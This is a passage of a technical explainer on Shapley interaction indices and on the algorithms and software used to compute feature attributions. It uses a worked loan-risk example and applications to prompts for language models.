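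Words often interact in language models. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) examines a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In "I have never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each got a negative score, but their combination got a strongly positive one (0.818, where the output is a probability). In another review, "only" and "good" were each positive, but "only good" was negative. A chart with one bar per word has to include these joint effects in the bars for the single words.

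Statisticians call such a joint effect an interaction. It depends on how a model combines features, not on whether they tend to occur together in the data. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a bike-rental model whose response to wind speed depends on the temperature. The two features would interact in this model even if they were unrelated in the weather records. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) traces the idea of interaction to Ronald Fisher's analysis of farm experiments in the 1920s. Game theorists had no measure of the interaction between two players until 1999.

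### Joint effects and dividends

To measure the interaction of two features $i$ and $j$, compare what they add together with what each adds separately, when the features in some coalition $S$ are already known:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is the discrete derivative of the pair. For the missed payment and the high balance, with nothing else known, it is $40 - 20 - 10 + 10 = 20$. With the short tenure known, it is $52 - 32 - 22 + 22$, which is also 20.

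A positive result means that the features reinforce each other. Latitude and longitude do this in a model of house prices, since neither fixes a location without the other. A negative result means that they overlap. If either of two facts is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1, each adds 1 alone, but both together also add only 1, so the discrete derivative is −1. For a larger group $T$, the same idea gives a longer alternating sum:

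$$\Delta_T(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(S \cup L)$$

When nothing outside the group is known, $S$ is empty and the result is the group's Harsanyi dividend, also called a Möbius coefficient and written here as $m(T)$. It is what the group adds beyond everything its smaller subgroups add. In the loan example, the only nonzero dividends are the three pieces from the uniqueness proof: 10 for the missed payment, 12 for the short tenure, and 20 for the missed payment and high balance together. The expected output for any coalition is the base value plus the dividends of all the groups inside it.

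The Shapley value can then be written without any orders or marginal contributions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

Shapley's rule gives each feature its own dividend, half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of the dividend of every triple, and so on. Enouen and Liu think this version shows what the rule does much more clearly than the usual formula. It also shows where each share came from, which a bar chart leaves out.

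Reporting all the dividends would describe the value function completely, but there is one for every nonempty coalition, which is usually far too many to read. In practice, people report scores for groups up to some maximum size, usually pairs. With thirty features, that still means 465 scores. If the model combines three or more features, part of the prediction belongs to groups that get no score of their own. Interaction indices differ in how they treat that part.

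### Stopping at pairs

Suppose the lender's model adds another 6 points when all three facts about the applicant are known, which raises her predicted risk from 52% to 58%. Everything else stays the same. The Shapley values each rise by 2, to 22, 12 and 14. We now have to score the three single features and the three pairs, and decide where among those scores the 6 points go.

The axioms that settled the matter for single features no longer do so. Take the 6-point effect by itself. The three features are interchangeable in it, so by symmetry each single feature must get the same score $s$ and each pair the same score $p$. Efficiency requires all the scores to add up to 6:

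$$3s + 3p = 6$$

When only single features get scores, there is no $p$, so $s$ must be 2. When pairs also get scores, $s = 2$ and $p = 0$ still works, but so do $s = 0$ and $p = 2$, or $s = -1$ and $p = 3$. Each index therefore needs a further condition to choose among these solutions, and researchers have proposed several.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed the first, the Shapley interaction index, in 1999. It averages a pair's discrete derivative over all coalitions of the other features:

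$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

The discrete derivative of the missed payment and high balance is 20 without the short tenure and 26 with it, so the pair's score is the average, 23. For each of the other two pairs, the derivatives are 0 and 6, so the score is 3. The extra condition behind this index is the recursive axiom, which defines a pair's score by the scores of single features. The Shapley value of the high balance would be 23 if the missed payment were known from the start and zero if it never became known, and the pair's score is the difference between the two.

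That is a natural reading of "interaction", but the index does not satisfy efficiency. Single features keep their Shapley values, which already add up to the 48 points between the base value and the prediction. Adding the pairs' scores brings the total to 77.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values restore efficiency, with $n$ as the size of the largest group that gets a score. For $n = 2$, the pairs keep the scores above, and each feature gives back half of the score of every pair it belongs to:

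$$\phi_i^{(2)} = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}$$

The missed payment gets $22 - 13 = 9$, the high balance $12 - 13 = -1$, and the short tenure $14 - 3 = 11$. Lundberg and others had already used this pairwise version to extend SHAP. For larger $n$, the corrections involve the Bernoulli numbers. Once $n$ reaches the number of features, which is 3 in this example, the scores are the dividends, and the high balance's score goes back from −1 to 0.

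In 2020 Mukund Sundararajan and others proposed the Shapley-Taylor index. It adds the condition that an effect involving more features than the maximum group size is shared only among groups of that size. Single features therefore keep their own dividends, 10, 0 and 12. The three pairs share the three-way effect's 6 points equally and score 22, 2 and 2.

Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, starts from a different property of Shapley values. Among all ways to give each feature one score, Shapley values come closest to reproducing the whole value function by addition, if one measures the errors in a particular way. Faith-Shap extends this to pairs by choosing the scores $I_T$ that minimise

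$$\sum_{S} \mu(S) \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le 2} I_T \Bigr)^2$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the weight on coalition $S$, and where the fit must be exact when no features are known and when all are. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices that minimise an error of this kind, only one satisfies the extended versions of Shapley's four axioms. They call this closeness "faithfulness". It is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation to a model, because it takes the value function for granted, with whatever unrealistic inputs or assumptions went into it.

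| | Shapley interaction index | n-Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 22 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| High balance | 12 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Short tenure | 14 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Payment and balance | 23 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Payment and tenure | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Balance and tenure | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values match here only because there are three features. If a model had an effect that needed four features at once, n-Shapley values would assign a third of it to each of the six pairs, while Faith-Shap would assign three tenths to each.

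All four indices keep the extended versions of additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom:

| Index | Efficiency | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | A pair's score is the change in one feature's score when the other becomes known |
| n-Shapley values | Yes | The largest groups score as in the Shapley interaction index |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Larger effects go only to groups of the maximum size |
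| Faith-Shap | Yes | The scores fit the value function as closely as possible |

### What a score of −1 means

The high balance never lowers the applicant's predicted risk. It has no effect on its own or when added to the short tenure, but it raises the risk by 20 points when added to the missed payment and by 26 when added to both. An applicant who saw "high balance: −1" would probably conclude that her balance had slightly lowered her risk.

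The −1 corrects for overcounting. Each of the three pairs receives 3 points from the 6-point effect, which makes 9 in all, so each of the three single-feature scores is reduced by 1. The balance's overall contribution, its Shapley value, is its own score plus half the score of each of its pairs: $-1 + 11.5 + 1.5 = 12$. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that Shapley interactions in general can be added back together like this. The Shapley-Taylor scores also give $0 + 11 + 1 = 12$. The two indices assign different amounts to the balance by itself, but with either one, a reader who looks only at the single-feature rows will miss most of the 12 points.

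The −1 improves the fit. The next table compares the true expected outputs with the sums of the scores for the known features and their pairs.

| Known features | True output | Shapley values only | Shapley-Taylor | n-Shapley, Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 20% | 32% | 20% | 19% |
| High balance | 10% | 22% | 10% | 9% |
| Short tenure | 22% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Payment, balance | 40% | 44% | 42% | 41% |
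| Payment, tenure | 32% | 46% | 34% | 33% |
| Balance, tenure | 22% | 36% | 24% | 23% |
| All three | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Shapley-Taylor is exact when one feature is known and off by 2 points when two are. The other two indices are off by 1 point in all six cases, which halves the total squared error from 12 to 6. Shapley values alone give a squared error of 700, so most of the improvement comes from including pairs at all. For this applicant, a preference among the indices would be hard to justify on fit alone, and the Shapley-Taylor row for the high balance is at least easy to explain, because the high balance adds nothing when it is the only feature known.

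The choice of index can matter much more than this. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair costs the group 0.1 because its members may not cooperate, so the whole group produces 5.5 units. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, so working together appears to help. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.09, so working together appears to hurt. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0, so n-Shapley values give each person 0.5 and show no interaction.

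Shapley-Taylor, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap average the same numbers with different weights. Two people's joint effect is +1.9 if nobody else is present, because together they make the task possible. It is −1.1 if one other person is present, and −0.1 if two or more are. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of the weight on the case where nobody else is present, the Shapley interaction index 10%, and Faith-Shap less than 5%.

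Tsai and colleagues regard Faith-Shap's answer as the intuitive one, since in most groups an extra pair lowers output by about 0.1. They also note that if each pair lowers output by 0.2, the full group produces nothing, and Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair even though any group of two to ten produces something. They object that Shapley-Taylor's single-feature scores ignore everything a feature does in combination with others. But Faith-Shap has a weakness in the same example, because it credits each person with 0.95 when a person working alone produces nothing.

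Researchers show no sign of agreeing on which interaction index to use. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, in *SHAP-IQ* (2023), call the search for a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question. Kim and Lee, in *TT-FSI* (2026), consider Faith-Shap "the principled choice when explanation fidelity matters". The *shapiq* software package (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) computes 18 indices and related quantities and leaves the choice to the user. Muschalik and colleagues also narrow the gap between the two camps a little by showing that pairwise n-Shapley values minimise an error like Faith-Shap's, with slightly different weights.

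### Additive models

The disagreement disappears when no effect in the model involves more features than the largest group that gets a score. In the original loan example, where the prediction was 52%, every efficient index in the table gives 10, 0 and 12 to the single features, 20 to the pair of missed payment and high balance, and zero to the other pairs.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove a general version of this for generalized additive models. Such a model adds up separate functions of its features:

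$$f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The simplest of these models sum only single-feature terms. Each $f_i$ can be any curve, so the effect of income might rise steeply at first and then level off. A person can understand the model from one plot per feature. Statisticians developed these models in the 1980s because they were more flexible than straight lines. According to Enouen and Liu, people now choose them because they are simpler than neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Versions that add terms for a few pairs of features often predict almost as well as those more complex models on tabular data.

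If a model of this kind has no term with more than $n$ features, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same scores when each uses groups of up to $n$ features. These scores are the values of the model's own terms for the case in question. For $n = 1$, ordinary Shapley values therefore recover the curves of a simple additive model, however nonlinear the curves are. To check this with standard software, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model without interactions on census data about travel to work, computed Kernel SHAP values for many people, and plotted the values for one feature against the model's own curve for it. The points lay almost exactly on the curve.

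The guarantee holds only if absent features are handled by the marginal rule or the features are independent. In the earlier example, the model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of it, so the model contains no interaction. The marginal rule gives a dividend of 1 to $x_1$ and zero to everything else. The conditional rule gives each feature a dividend of 1 and the pair −1, because either feature alone is enough to determine the output. The negative score reflects the overlap in the data, which may be worth knowing, but a developer should not take it as a sign that the model combines $x_1$ and $x_2$.

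Even with independent features, how much of an effect counts as joint depends on the baseline. When a model multiplies two features that both average zero, as in the earlier example, all of its output is interaction. If both features average 1 instead, and the case to explain is $(3, 2)$, the base value is 1 and the prediction is 6. The single features get dividends of 2 and 1, and the pair gets 2. Bordt and von Luxburg prove a one-to-one correspondence between value functions and ways of writing the model as a sum of terms. An additive model with interactions can be written as many different sums, so choosing a value function means choosing one of them.

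They also measured how much interaction ordinary models contain, using the average size of the feature groups behind a prediction, with more weight on groups with larger dividends. They compared additive models, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four datasets and found that the amount varied greatly. A random forest that predicted income relied on very large groups of features, so a chart that stops at pairs would have to spread much of the model's behaviour across scores for single features and pairs.

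Models with more interaction were not reliably more accurate. The additive models did fairly well, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high levels of interaction and were often less accurate than the additive models. But they are easy to explain by showing the handful of past cases that determined the prediction. A model with many interactions is therefore hard to explain by adding up scores, but may be easy to explain in another way.

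### Interactions from gradients

Integrated Hessians extend integrated gradients to pairs of features. They apply integrated gradients to a model, then again to each feature's score, to see which other features that score depends on. Butler and colleagues extend this to groups of three or more features. They fitted a model to 500 noisy examples of a made-up function of eight features, which included the products $x_1x_2x_3$, $x_5x_6$ and $x_6x_7x_8$, and recovered the right combinations from the model. When they applied the method to house prices in Taipei, the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to act jointly.

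For a purely additive model, Integrated Hessians correctly gives every pair a score of zero. But when features interact, it assigns part of the interaction to the single-feature scores. Baniecki and colleagues show this with the function $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, the output is 10. $x_1$ alone contributes 1 and the combination contributes 9, while $x_2$ has no effect without $x_1$. Integrated Hessians gives 2 to $x_1$, 4 to $x_2$ and only 4 to the pair. The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in piecewise-linear neural networks, a common type.

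Baniecki and colleagues also object that most interaction indices give each pair a single score, which cannot show which feature influences which. Their alternative keeps one feature present and measures how the others change its score. With integrated gradients as the underlying method, the example splits into 1 for $x_1$ alone, 3 for the influence of $x_2$ on the score of $x_1$, and 6 for the influence of $x_1$ on the score of $x_2$. With Shapley values, the two influences are always equal and add up to the Shapley-Taylor score for the pair. The asymmetry thus comes from how integrated gradients divide a product, and is not evidence that one feature causes a change in the other.

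### Is the interaction what the reader wants?

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu argue in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020) that an interaction's importance is not the same as its attribution. In their example, a model correctly classifies the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" as negative, but Shapley-Taylor and integrated Hessians both give the pair "bad, awful" a positive score.

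Suppose "bad" alone lowers the model's output by 6 points, "awful" alone also lowers it by 6, and the two together lower it by 8. The second word partly repeats the first, so the interaction is $-8 + 6 + 6 = +4$. This correctly measures the overlap, but a reader who sees a positive bar beside "bad, awful" may well think the model has misunderstood the review.

Tsang and colleagues therefore separate two jobs. Their system, Archipelago, first finds groups of features that interact, and then scores each group by everything it does when the rest of the input is blank:

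$$\text{score}(T) = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$$

The pair "bad, awful" gets −8. In the loan example, the missed payment and high balance get $40 - 10 = 30$ points. This is 10 more than their interaction of 20 because it includes the 10 points that the missed payment adds alone.

Archipelago finds the groups by computing each pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all other features absent and once with all of them present, and averaging the squares. Tsang and colleagues tested this on four artificial functions, some with effects that required as many as twenty features at once. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four. The Shapley interaction index did so on one and performed close to chance on the others. The test somewhat favored Archipelago, because the functions had their interactions in the kinds of situation it checks, but the results show how easily an index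 that averages over many coalitions can miss an effect that appears in very few.

The scores are guaranteed to add up to the prediction only if the groups don't overlap, so Archipelago merges any that do. This works well in the original loan example, where the missed payment and high balance together score 30 points and the short tenure scores 12, for a total of 42. With the 6-point effect added, all three pairs interact to some degree, and merging them leaves one group with a score of 48, which doesn't show how the features contribute to that total. Tsang and colleagues allow for a cut-off that ignores weak interactions. A suitable cut-off would restore the scores of 30 and 12 but leave out the 6 points.

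Muschalik and colleagues prefer interaction indices to scores for a group's whole contribution because indices subtract what the smaller groups already account for, and because they form an unbroken range from Shapley values to the full list of dividends. In the loan example, a chart that showed 10 points for the missed payment and 30 for the missed payment and high balance together would count the 10 points twice. Efficient interaction scores can appear in one chart without this double counting, though users may or may not find such a chart helpful.

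The objection also rests partly on Tsang and colleagues' view that an explanation should agree with people's prior beliefs. They test their scores against human annotators' labels, which is closer to testing what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than to testing faithfulness. The +4 for "bad, awful" correctly describes the model, and a developer checking whether the model counts repeated insults in full would want to see it. Enouen and Liu, who helped create Archipelago, list its measures of interaction strength and group effect as separate scores. In the film review, −8 is the two words' effect on the prediction and +4 is how far they repeated each other, so a bar labelled only "bad, awful" could represent either.

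## How are the scores computed when there are many features?

Shapley's formula uses every coalition, and a model with $M$ features has $2^M$ of them.

| Features | Coalitions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

A computer that evaluated a thousand coalitions a second would take about twelve days to score one applicant with thirty features. Evaluating each coalition usually takes many runs of the model, because the marginal rule averages over many past cases. No computer could evaluate every coalition of a thousand features.

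*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by how they remove features and, separately, by how they compute the scores without evaluating every coalition. Even if an algorithm computes the scores exactly, they still have every weakness of the marginal or conditional rule used to remove features.

### Random orders

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all orders, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. With $M$ features, each order requires evaluating $M+1$ coalitions and gives one estimate for every feature.

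In the original loan example, a single order gives the missed payment either 10 or 30 points instead of 20, so it is always off by 10. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, to about 1 point after 100 orders and 0.1 after 10,000. The short tenure adds 12 points in every order, so one order is enough for it. Features that interact strongly need the most sampling. (Some algorithms save effort by concentrating on the top-k features.)

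The changes in any single order add up to exactly 42 points, the gap between the base value and the prediction. The estimated scores therefore also add up to 42, however few orders are used to compute them. The bars in a user's chart can have the right total and still be individually inaccurate.

One improvement that takes little computation is to follow each order with its reverse. The missed payment then comes before the high balance in one order and after it in the other, so averaging the two orders splits the joint effect of these two features equally between them. When no effect involves more than two features, one order and its reverse already give the exact Shapley values. With the extra 6-point effect of all three facts, one order (payment, balance, tenure) and its reverse give averages of 23 for payment, 10 for balance and 15 for tenure, while the correct values are 22, 12 and 14.

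### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the scores whose sums best reproduce the expected outputs:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<M} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{s\,(M-s)\binom{M}{s}}$$

A regression over all the coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values if it is weighted by the Shapley kernel and its fit is exact when no features are known and when all are. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of the coalitions.

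With three features, the six remaining coalitions all have the same weight. With thirty, a coalition of one feature has 40 million times the weight of a coalition of fifteen. Of the more than a billion coalitions, the 60 in which exactly one feature is known or exactly one is unknown carry 26% of the total weight. They are informative because they show a feature's effect alone and its effect when all the others are known.

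*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven estimators on eight datasets, with about 100 coalitions per feature. The mean squared error of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, was 3 to 16 times smaller than that of permutation sampling.

KernelSHAP works better when each sampled coalition of features is paired with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Any value function is the sum of an "even" part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an "odd" part, which gives them values of equal size and opposite sign. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, because in the even part, whatever a feature adds to one coalition, it takes away from another of equal weight. Sampling in pairs lets the regression fit the odd part separately.

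Fitting a more flexible model than a sum of single-feature scores can also reduce the error. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for groups of features to the regression, then divides each term equally among the features in its group. The result still converges on the Shapley values as the sample grows to include every coalition, but the computing time rises with the square of the number of terms. OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only terms from the odd part and uses boosted trees to pick the promising ones.

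A simpler approach is to fit a proxy, a second model that predicts the expected output from the list of known features, and report the proxy's own Shapley values. This table compares some of these methods by their mean squared error, with permutation sampling set to 1:

| Estimator | Cancer (30 features) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
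| OddSHAP | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Boosted-tree proxy | 3.8 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| FourierSHAP, a proxy with few terms | 700 | 49 | 70 |

Proxies can give much worse estimates than random orders. If a proxy cannot represent the true value function, its Shapley values may stay wrong however many times the model is run.

### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, Shapley values can be computed exactly in a reasonable time. A tree sorts cases by a series of questions and ends in leaves, each with its own output. Suppose one leaf predicts a 50% risk of default for people who missed a payment and have a high balance. In the training data, 20% of applicants missed a payment, and half of those had a high balance. When a feature is unknown, the usual version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. With nothing known, this leaf contributes $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.5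 = 5$ points. Knowing that the applicant missed a payment replaces 0.2 with 1 and raises the contribution to 25 points. Knowing only that her balance is high replaces 0.5 with 1 and raises it to 10, and knowing both raises it to 50. The leaf's Shapley values are therefore 30 points for the missed payment and 15 for the balance.

TreeSHAP is fast partly because a feature that isn't tested on the path to a leaf is a null player for that leaf, so its Shapley value there is zero. If each path has six tests, each leaf involves at most six features, even in a model with a thousand. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can then sum the results over all leaves and trees.

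The multipliers save more work. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, describe how a later version, Linear TreeSHAP, stores them in a polynomial. Here it is

$$(y+5)(y+2) = y^2 + 7y + 10$$

The coefficients 1, 7 and 10, multiplied by the starting 5 points, give the leaf's total contribution over all coalitions of zero, one and two known features. Shapley's formula uses only these totals because it gives coalitions of the same size equal weight. For a leaf that depends on twenty features, multiplying out the polynomial takes a few hundred steps, while evaluating every coalition separately would take about a million.

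"Exact" refers to the arithmetic. According to SelfExplainML's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations)*, the version that uses training shares approximates the marginal rule, so its scores can differ from those the marginal rule gives with a set of past cases.

### Networks that output the scores

A company that explains millions of predictions can spread the computation across them by training a neural network to output the scores directly, which is called amortized estimation. As Enouen and Liu (2025) describe it in *INSTASHAP*, FastSHAP trains the network on KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over many cases and coalitions. Training doesn't require computing any Shapley values beforehand. Once trained, the network scores a new case in one pass.

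*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains a network to predict the scores from noisy estimates that take little compute, such as those from KernelSHAP with a small sample. A network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of the estimates for similar cases, so random errors largely cancel, though a consistent bias would remain. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends the idea to neural operators, which are networks whose inputs are whole functions measured on a grid. It works on grids of different sizes but does not account for interactions between regions.

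The network saves computation but does not guarantee accurate scores for any single case. It may do well on average and badly for an unusual applicant, who may also be the most likely to ask for an explanation. Running permutation sampling on a few cases would show how large the errors are.

### Estimating interactions

SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, estimates interaction indices for any model. For each group of features, it multiplies every sampled output by a weight that depends on how many of the group's features are known, then averages the results. Every model run therefore contributes to every group's score. But the estimates are noisy because each one combines large positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel.

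Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove that for groups of up to $k$ features, with $k$ at least 2, the variance can grow in proportion to

$$\frac{M^{k-1}}{\text{number of sampled coalitions}}$$

By this bound, estimating scores for triples takes 30 times as many samples as for pairs when there are 30 features, and 1,000 times as many when there are 1,000. KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends the regression to interactions, is more accurate but needs enough samples to fit every score. With 1,000 features, there are 500,500 scores for single features and pairs.

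TreeSHAP-IQ, the method in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, avoids sampling for tree models. It extends the polynomial calculation to groups of features and computes exact interactions of any size in one pass through each tree, though there can be too many groups to list every score. In a model of California house prices, TreeSHAP attributed an increase in one prediction to latitude. TreeSHAP-IQ showed that most of this increase came from latitude and longitude together.

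TT-FSI, by Kim and Lee, computes exact Faith-Shap scores for any model, given the model's expected output for every coalition. Previous software built a table with a row and a column for every coalition, which for 20 features would hold about a trillion numbers. Kim and Lee noticed that the weights in Faith-Shap's formula depend only on the sizes of two coalitions, so an algorithm can go through the features one by one and keep two running counts. TT-FSI handles 20 features, or about a million coalitions, in under ten seconds. That time excludes computing the expected outputs, of which there would be about a billion with 30 features.

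### Attributing an answer to parts of a prompt

A prompt to a language model can easily contain several hundred words. To score them, researchers treat each word or sentence as a feature and replace the absent ones with a mask. They also need to turn the model's output into a number. For a classifier, the number can be the score of the chosen class. For written answers, it usually measures how probable the original answer remains when parts of the prompt are hidden.

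Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle about a thousand features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the value function as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\,F(T)$$

The sign of a group's term flips whenever one more of its members becomes known. SPEX's sparsity assumption is that nearly all the coefficients $F(T)$ are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small groups, typically of fewer than five features.

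SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred sums. If a sum contains a single large coefficient, certain changes to the masks flip the coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its group of features. This is similar to how an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. The algorithm then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another sum with a single large coefficient, and repeats. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so a thousand features require about 50% more runs than a hundred.

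Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on questions about longer texts. They masked the input at random and measured how much of the variation in the model's output each explanation reproduced. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature. On the same kinds of data, SHAP scores did worse than always guessing the average output. The test partly explains this, since random masks hide about half of the words, whereas the Shapley kernel puts most weight on coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. SHAP scores are still unsuitable for predicting what happens when half of a prompt disappears, although a review with half its words missing is an unrealistic input.

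Kang and colleagues give the example of a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. When asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever", OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation better than the separate scores for "trolley" do, but rewriting the puzzle without those words would test it more directly.

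SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain one output with a hundred features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by also assuming that important interactions are hierarchical, so if three words matter jointly, some of the pairs among them should matter too. It masks the prompt at random, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients reproduced the outputs nearly as well as the full set.

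The direct evidence for hierarchy comes from a film-review classifier and a model that matches images with captions. In both, when one feature was removed from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. Butler and colleagues did not measure this for the larger Llama models they studied, but ProxySPEX also reproduced those models' outputs better than single-feature scores did. The inputs were 64 to 128 sentences or 256 to 512 words long. By the formula that set the number of model runs, explaining a single 512-word prompt took between about 9,000 and 37,000 runs.

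ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, uses additivity to correct a proxy's errors. The true value function is the proxy plus a remainder, so the true scores are the proxy's scores plus the remainder's. ProxySHAP computes the proxy's scores exactly and estimates the remainder's with SHAP-IQ's method. The corrected scores converge on the true ones, but the correction adds SHAP-IQ's noise. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples far exceeds $M^{k-1}$. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and without the correction it worked with more than a thousand features. Many of the models it explained were themselves boosted trees, which favours a tree proxy, but ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks.

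### If many interactions matter

| Methods | Guarantee | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, TreeSHAP-IQ | Exact for trees | An unsuitable value function |
| TT-FSI | Exact for any model | Too many coalitions to evaluate |
| Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, PolySHAP, OddSHAP, SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, corrected ProxySHAP | Converge as the sample grows | Too small a sample |
| SPEX | Depends on sparsity | Many small interactions, or large groups |
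| ProxySPEX, uncorrected ProxySHAP | Depend on how well the proxy fits | Interactions that the trees miss |
| FastSHAP and similar networks | None for a single case | Unusual cases |

Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without sparsity. If many coefficients of similar size fall into the same sum, the algorithm cannot separate them. ProxySPEX can fail even when interactions are few. Suppose an output depends only on whether an odd number of three particular words are present. No single word or pair changes the average output, so a tree that chooses one question at a time has no basis for its first choice. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees perform poorly on functions that are sparse but not hierarchical.

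*SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) bounds the error that discarding terms of the model causes in a Shapley value when features are independent. The error is at most the overall size of the discarded part multiplied by a factor that depends on the discarded terms and the case. When that factor is moderate, discarding a small part changes the scores only slightly, but many negligible terms can add up to a large part. Users of a sparse method should therefore check how well it predicts outputs for masks that it did not train on. A poor fit is a clear sign that the scores may be wrong, but one feature's score can be wrong even when the average fit is good.

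### What users of shap and shapiq get by default

The *shap* package for Python has separate tools for trees, linear models, neural networks and arbitrary functions. Its main interface defaults to an "auto" setting, which, according to SHAP's documentation, tries to pick the best algorithm for the model and the masking method. If the user supplies a table of background cases, the package fills in absent features with values from it. If the user groups correlated features in a hierarchy, the package computes Owen values instead of Shapley values, using only coalitions that respect the grouping.

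Users can easily overlook the default limits on the number of evaluations. Tessl's listing of the SHAP package's functions gives permutation sampling a default of 500 evaluations, with error bounds switched off. That covers eight orders and their reverses for thirty features, but less than one order for a thousand. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP's automatic setting is $2M + 2048$ evaluations for $M$ features. This is enough to include every coalition when there are at most eleven features, but with thirty features it covers only 2,108 of more than a billion coalitions. The R function *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it samples until the scores are sufficiently precise and reports their standard errors.

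The *shapiq* package estimates interactions as well as Shapley values. Muschalik and colleagues released it in 2024 with seven algorithms for interactions, seven for Shapley values alone, and exact scores for 2,042 test problems. It now also offers SPEX. But its tool for tabular data uses the marginal rule and, unless the user asks for something else, computes ordinary Shapley values. The choice of index determines the algorithm: KernelSHAP for Shapley values, KernelSHAP-IQ for n-Shapley values, and a regression for Faith-Shap.

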